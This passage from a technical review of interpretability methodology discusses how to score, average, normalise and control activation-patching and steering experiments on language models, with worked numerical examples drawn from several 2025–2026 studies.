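Text can also preserve the effect of an edit. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. While the model was writing, they flipped its internal representation of that bit at one token but left the written token unchanged.

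Under one set of rules for the moves, the next state followed the flipped bit in 90% of cases, and the final answer followed it in 85%. Under another set, the figures were 66% and 72%. These percentages cover only the replies that were correct up to the edit, which made up 77% of all replies under the first set and 46% under the second. The one-step effect predicted the final answer well in this experiment, probably because the model wrote the altered state into its reply and computed the later states from it.

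The difference between the two experiments suggests that a change at one token is likely to last if the model's later steps depend on that token or on the edited activation, a dependence that Shih and colleagues trained into their model. The change is less likely to last if the model can recompute the answer from the prompt.

### Scoring a complete answer

Scoring every token of an answer extends the measure past the first step, but without an end marker the sum still covers every reply that begins with those words. "Yes" includes "Yes, but only outdoors". Chat models finish a turn with a special token, so the experimenter can add its log-probability:

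log p(complete answer) = log p(answer) + log p(end marker | answer)

Suppose an intervention leaves the probability of "Yes" at 0.8 but lowers the probability of stopping there from 0.6 to 0.1. The first token's log-probability doesn't change, but the log-probability of the complete answer falls by 1.79 nats. The model may now be adding a warning, which is a real change in the answer, or only writing a longer reply such as "Yes, it is". Reporting the log-probabilities of "Yes" and of stopping separately shows that only the second changed, and reading a few replies shows whether the answer's meaning changed.

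A whole-answer score only counts replies that begin with the exact wording the experimenter chose in advance. The reply "Sure! Yes." adds nothing to the score for "Yes", so scoring the whole answer doesn't solve the problem of preambles. For similar reasons, Wang and colleagues call for comparing whole-answer scores with written replies.

### Behaviour spread over a long reply

Some behaviours have no single answer token. "She has driven" and "she has been driving" differ in grammatical aspect, but both verbs begin with "has". In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) therefore steered at every generated token and classified the finished sentences by tense and aspect. They didn't count a sentence as a success if it lacked a verb or became repetitive. A first-token score can't detect a sentence that starts well and then becomes repetitive.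 With the best layer and strength for each setting, they changed the tense of freely written sentences 94% of the time in a Llama model and 96% in a Qwen model, but the aspect only 66% and 51% of the time. When the models had to copy or transform a given sentence, success rates ranged from 18% to 73%.

Generating and judging text for every component would be expensive. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead score two long replies written in advance. To find heads that control style, they ask the model the same question once in prose and once in verse and save both replies. Then they run the prose prompt, patch in one head's activation from the verse prompt, and compute

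score = log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply)

Both terms come from the patched model. The formula doesn't subtract the score without the patch, but that score is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change their ranking.

The method uses evidence from the whole reply and doesn't require choosing a word to represent verse, but it depends heavily on the two saved replies. A head could make verse more likely in general while making this particular poem less likely, just as "doctor" can become less likely while "physician" becomes more likely. And if the poem has 100 tokens and the prose reply 80, damage that lowers each token's log-probability by 0.05 nats lowers the score by 1 nat without changing the preferred style. With a shorter poem, the same damage could raise the score.

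As with shorter answers, most of the score can come from the first few tokens, because after a line or two of the poem the model may assign high probability to more verse with or without the patch.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts per task. They ranked the heads, steered the top ones and had a larger model judge the generated text. A reply counted as a success only if it received top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, 40% of replies succeeded. Two baselines chose heads with trained classifiers or at random, and the better of them reached 34%. Ranking the heads by attribution patching also reached 40%, but ranking them by the effect of setting them to zero did worse than either baseline.

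On new datasets, the success rate of steering ranged from 10–30% for sycophancy to 40–80% for refusal. Successful steering is also weak evidence that the top-ranked heads are the right ones. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, and in some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a selected few.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave open whether a single-token score would have picked the same heads. Ranking the heads by both scores on the same prompts would show how much using long replies changes the ranking. Steering with the top heads from each ranking would then show which score better predicts the text the model writes.

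## How should effects be combined, normalised and tested against chance?

Papers usually average effects over many prompts and often divide them by a reference value. Either step can change the conclusion even when every log-probability is correct.

### Averaging over prompts

The mean of several log-probabilities is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities, so it depends on the ratio by which each probability changes. A prompt where the target is very unlikely can therefore dominate the average if the target's probability changes by a large factor.

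Suppose an intervention leaves the target's probability at 0.5 on one prompt and raises it from 0.0001 to 0.01 on another. The log-probability gains are 0 and 4.6 nats, with a mean of 2.3 nats, but the mean probability rises by only 0.005. A reader who saw only the 2.3 nats might think the target had become ten times as likely on a typical prompt.

The two averages can move in opposite directions. If the first prompt's probability also falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the mean log-probability still rises by 1.15 nats, while the mean probability drops from 0.25 to 0.03. As with a single prompt, the right scale depends on whether the study is about the model's output or its mechanisms. If the study uses log-probability, plotting each prompt's effect against its starting log-probability shows whether a few rare targets produced the result. With many prompts, taking the median also limits the influence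 of these targets.

Some prompts contribute more measurements than others. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had models solve school maths problems step by step, then patched the vector from each token of the written solution into a run where the model had to answer directly. Longer solutions have more tokens to patch, so they calculated a success rate for each problem before averaging, which gives every problem equal weight.

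### Adding effects over components

Suppose the target starts at a probability of 0.5 and two components each add 2 to its logit. Either one alone raises the log-probability by 0.57 nats, but both together raise it by only 0.68, less than the 1.13 obtained by summing their separate effects. This shortfall is again due to saturation, and it almost disappears for rare targets. Starting from 0.001, each component alone adds 1.99 nats and the two together add 3.95.

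Raw probability has the opposite problem for rare targets, because it can make a joint effect look larger than the sum of its parts. If the target starts at 0.01 and two components each add 1 to its logit, the joint rise in probability is 1.8 times the sum of the separate rises. Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the peak effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. Measured by probability, the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The probability scale alone could produce ratios of that size. But they typically found a gap of at least 20% across their measures, including logit difference, so some of the gap probably comes from interactions between the layers.

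Heimersheim and Nanda expect most patching effects to add up when measured in logits. Yavuz tested this by measuring all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. On two-step questions, a subset's effect on the logit difference was typically about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects. On questions about capital cities, the effects added up almost perfectly.

Backup components can instead make the sum of individual effects too small. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups replace about 70% of what an ablated component contributed. A head that adds 2 to the logit would then seem to add only 0.6 when ablated alone. Shih and colleagues found a clear interaction among four attention connections that help a model update a stored bit. Their score was the share of predictions that followed the edited bit minus the share that followed the original. Ablating the layer 23 connection alone lowered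 the score by 0.069, the smallest drop of the four, but ablating it after the other three lowered the score by a further 0.258.

For this reason, a claim about a set of components requires testing those components together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* builds sets of heads one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen.

### Dividing by a reference value

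Prompts and models differ in how much there is to change, so researchers often report an effect as a fraction. The usual version for patching into a corrupted run is

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the target's log-probability is −7 in the corrupted run, −5 after the patch and −1 in the clean run, the patch recovers a third of the gap. Zhang and Nanda always normalise logit differences this way.

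Reporting an ablation's result as a fraction of the original effect leaves out how large that effect was. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* varies how many times the letters B and C appear in a prompt and measures how far this shifts the model's preference between two answer words. With all the Bs first, the shift was 0.239 logits, and ablating one head removed 91% of it. With the letters in random order, the shift was 3.184 logits, and ablating about seven heads removed 87%. The fractions are similar, but the ablations removed about 0.22 and 2.76 logits respectively. An error of 0.1 logits in the amount removed would change the first fraction by 42 percentage points and the second by 3.

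The order of averaging and dividing also matters when the reference is close to zero. Suppose a patch has an effect of 3 nats on a prompt with a 6-nat gap and 0.2 nats on a prompt with a 0.1-nat gap. The fractions are 50% and 200%, and their mean is 125%. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap gives 52%, which describes the two prompts much better.

Shih and colleagues used this ratio of means to compare steering in two models. They gave each model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a vector meant to restore the task. Their reference was the gain from replacing the activation at the final prompt position with its value from the unshuffled prompt, at every layer from the steering layer onwards. Steering produced 54% of the reference gain in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model. The reference gain was 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, so steering added about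 2.4 nats in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama. Llama therefore ranks first when the effect is measured as a fraction, but second when it is measured in nats. The uncertainty intervals for the fractions overlap, so neither ranking is reliable. Another intervention could also score above 100%, because the reference gain is not an upper limit.

Mehrafarin and colleagues divided by the probability after the patch:

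patch effect = (probability before − probability after) / probability after

If a patch lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch effect is 17. If it lowers it to 0.005, the effect is 179. The score grows without limit as the final probability approaches zero, so it was plotted on a log scale. Like the effects that Vig and colleagues measured, it is a ratio minus one, so adding one and taking the natural log gives the drop in log-probability, here 2.89 and 5.19 nats. Reporting that drop directly is simpler, and it also works when the patch raises the probability, which makes the patch effect negative and its logarithm undefined.

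A ratio becomes meaningless when the uncertainty interval for its denominator includes zero. If the denominator is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and that gap is 0.3 nats with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7, even the sign of the ratio is unknown. The effect in nats is still interpretable, so researchers should report that instead. In Shih and colleagues' study, the reference gain was positive in all 2,000 resamples of the prompts, so their ratios avoid this problem.

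### Clipping and the placebo patch

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested whether models use the reasoning in their prompts when they answer. They ran each question with and without written reasoning, then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the reasoning tokens of the other run, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as the drop in the log-probability of the whole reference answer, counting any rise as zero.

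This clipping turns noise into an apparent effect. Suppose a patch has no real effect, but its measured drops are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. Clipping sets the negative drops to zero. The positive drops average about 0.8s, so the overall mean is about 0.4s. With s = 0.5 nats, a patch with no effect would seem to lower the log-probability by about 0.2 nats. Testing more prompts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

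A placebo is therefore essential. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, clipped those drops too, and averaged over eight draws. They combined the two results into an index:

index = max(0, reasoning drop − placebo drop) / (reasoning drop + placebo drop)

If both patches produce only noise of the same size, both drops average 0.4s and the averages cancel. But the index clips the difference again on each prompt. With a placebo drop of exactly 0.4s, the clipped difference still averages 0.23s, so more than half of the bias remains. Subtracting unclipped drops and averaging over prompts would remove the bias.

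The index also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Drops of 0.002 and 0 nats give an index of 1, while drops of 2 and 1 nats give 0.33. The researchers set the index to zero when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001 nats, and never divide by less than 0.001. These limits prevent division by zero, but negligible effects can still score highly.

On 20 yes-or-no questions, the average index ranged from 0 in Qwen3-4B to 0.123 in a mixture-of-experts Phi model. A layer counted as "active" if its average was above zero. Since the index can't be negative, a single prompt scoring above zero makes a layer active. If the effects were pure noise larger than the 0.0001 limit, about a third of prompts would score above zero, and nearly every layer would count as active. Many layers were inactive, including all 36 in Qwen3-4B, so such noise can't have been present everywhere. It could still explain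 some of the layers with very small averages.

The placebo can understate the damage that patching does, which inflates the index. Both prompts begin with the same question, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the question's tokens are the same in both runs and patching them changes nothing. A placebo draw that falls mostly on the question therefore does less damage than a patch to other tokens would. The researchers also describe a check that replaces the reasoning activations with random noise, but they give no results for it.

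A low index is also hard to interpret. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the model may have already moved information from the reasoning to other tokens in layers before the patched one.

### Random vectors of the same length

For steering, the usual control is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. It tests whether any vector of that size would have the same effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to ablations in an image model.

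Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, drew random vectors and scaled them to the same length as the vectors that switch a model's output language. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the steering vector, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. At one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. In the late layers of a small Llama model, random vectors caused some drift between languages.

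Random vectors are a weak control, because most random directions barely affect anything the model uses. Shih and colleagues also tested meaningful vectors for comparison, all scaled to the length of the steering vector. The table gives each effect as a fraction of their reference gain.

| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
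| Average change between shuffled and correct prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

With only the random control, steering would have looked specific to the task in both models. In Qwen, however, a vector for a different task worked at least as well.

Yavuz found a similar problem with neurons. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference on capital-city questions by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect either, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The answer therefore depended on a roughly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the neurons carried the name of a city.

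The control should also repeat any search that produced the result. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that for 99.5% of problems, at least one patch made a Llama model give the right answer, although it answered only 8.7% correctly without patching. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each patched vector with a random one of the same length. The answer was still right 20.7% of the time, so most individual successes depended on the vector's content. But this doesn't test whether random vectors could also produce at least one success on 99.5% of problems. With 1,000 independent attempts per problem, a 1% success rate would produce at least one success on almost every problem. A matching control would try random vectors at every token and layer and count the problems with at least one success.

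*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses a control of this kind. It patches random activations into every head, ranks the heads by how well the random patches happen to work, and then patches the top ones together, as in the real experiment.

Many random draws are better than one because they show how often chance would match the result. Shih and colleagues compared their four connections with 1,000 random sets of four. Their set lowered the score by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for the random sets. This put it at the 99.6th percentile, though at least one random set had a larger effect.

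### Uncertainty intervals

A paired bootstrap estimates how much an average effect depends on the particular prompts tested. With 64 prompts, it works like this:

1. Calculate the effect on each prompt by subtracting the log-probability without the intervention from the one with it.
2. Draw 64 of these effects at random, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

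Pairing the two runs on each prompt matters because log-probabilities usually vary much more between prompts than effects do. With 64 prompts, if log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats in each run and the effects have one of 0.5, the standard error of the mean effect is 0.06 nats. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give 0.53. For a normalised effect, both the numerator and the denominator should be recalculated in each resample, as Shih and colleagues did.

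The bootstrap assumes that the resampled items are independent. Ten rewordings of one question should enter or leave a resample together, or the interval will be too narrow. Yavuz notes that the intervals for transfer between questions don't adjust for pairs that share a question. Repeating the same prompt doesn't add independent items. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, three of the four letter orderings give only one prompt for each count, so the study reports no prompt-sampling interval for them.

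Testing many components also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, about seven of their 95% intervals would exclude zero. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations from the average head doesn't solve this, since it would also flag about seven heads if the effects were normally distributed noise. The rule can also miss moderate effects when a few heads have very large ones, because these increase the standard deviation. Retesting the selected heads on new prompts is a better check.

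### Rounding and ties

Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20, so the two tokens tie. If the second logit rises to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125, and a change of 0.02 is recorded as 0.125. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax doesn't recover the lost digits.

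Yavuz found frequent exact ties in bfloat16 and did not count them as flips. Applying that rule to subsets of neurons changed one result from 4 of 10 questions to 3 of 10. To estimate the rounding noise, Yavuz repeated 30 measurements per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored computations, changes that would not affect the results in exact arithmetic. The largest discrepancy was 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. The effects of single neurons on the capital-city questions were too small for bfloat16's precision, so Yavuz reran that experiment in 32-bit arithmetic.

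Rounding can also affect the controls. Shih and colleagues required one set of comparison vectors to match the steering vector's length to within 0.001%, but converting to bfloat16 produced errors of up to about 0.012%. They treated that test as inconclusive because they had set the limit in advance, although a mismatch this small is unlikely to explain the large differences they measured.
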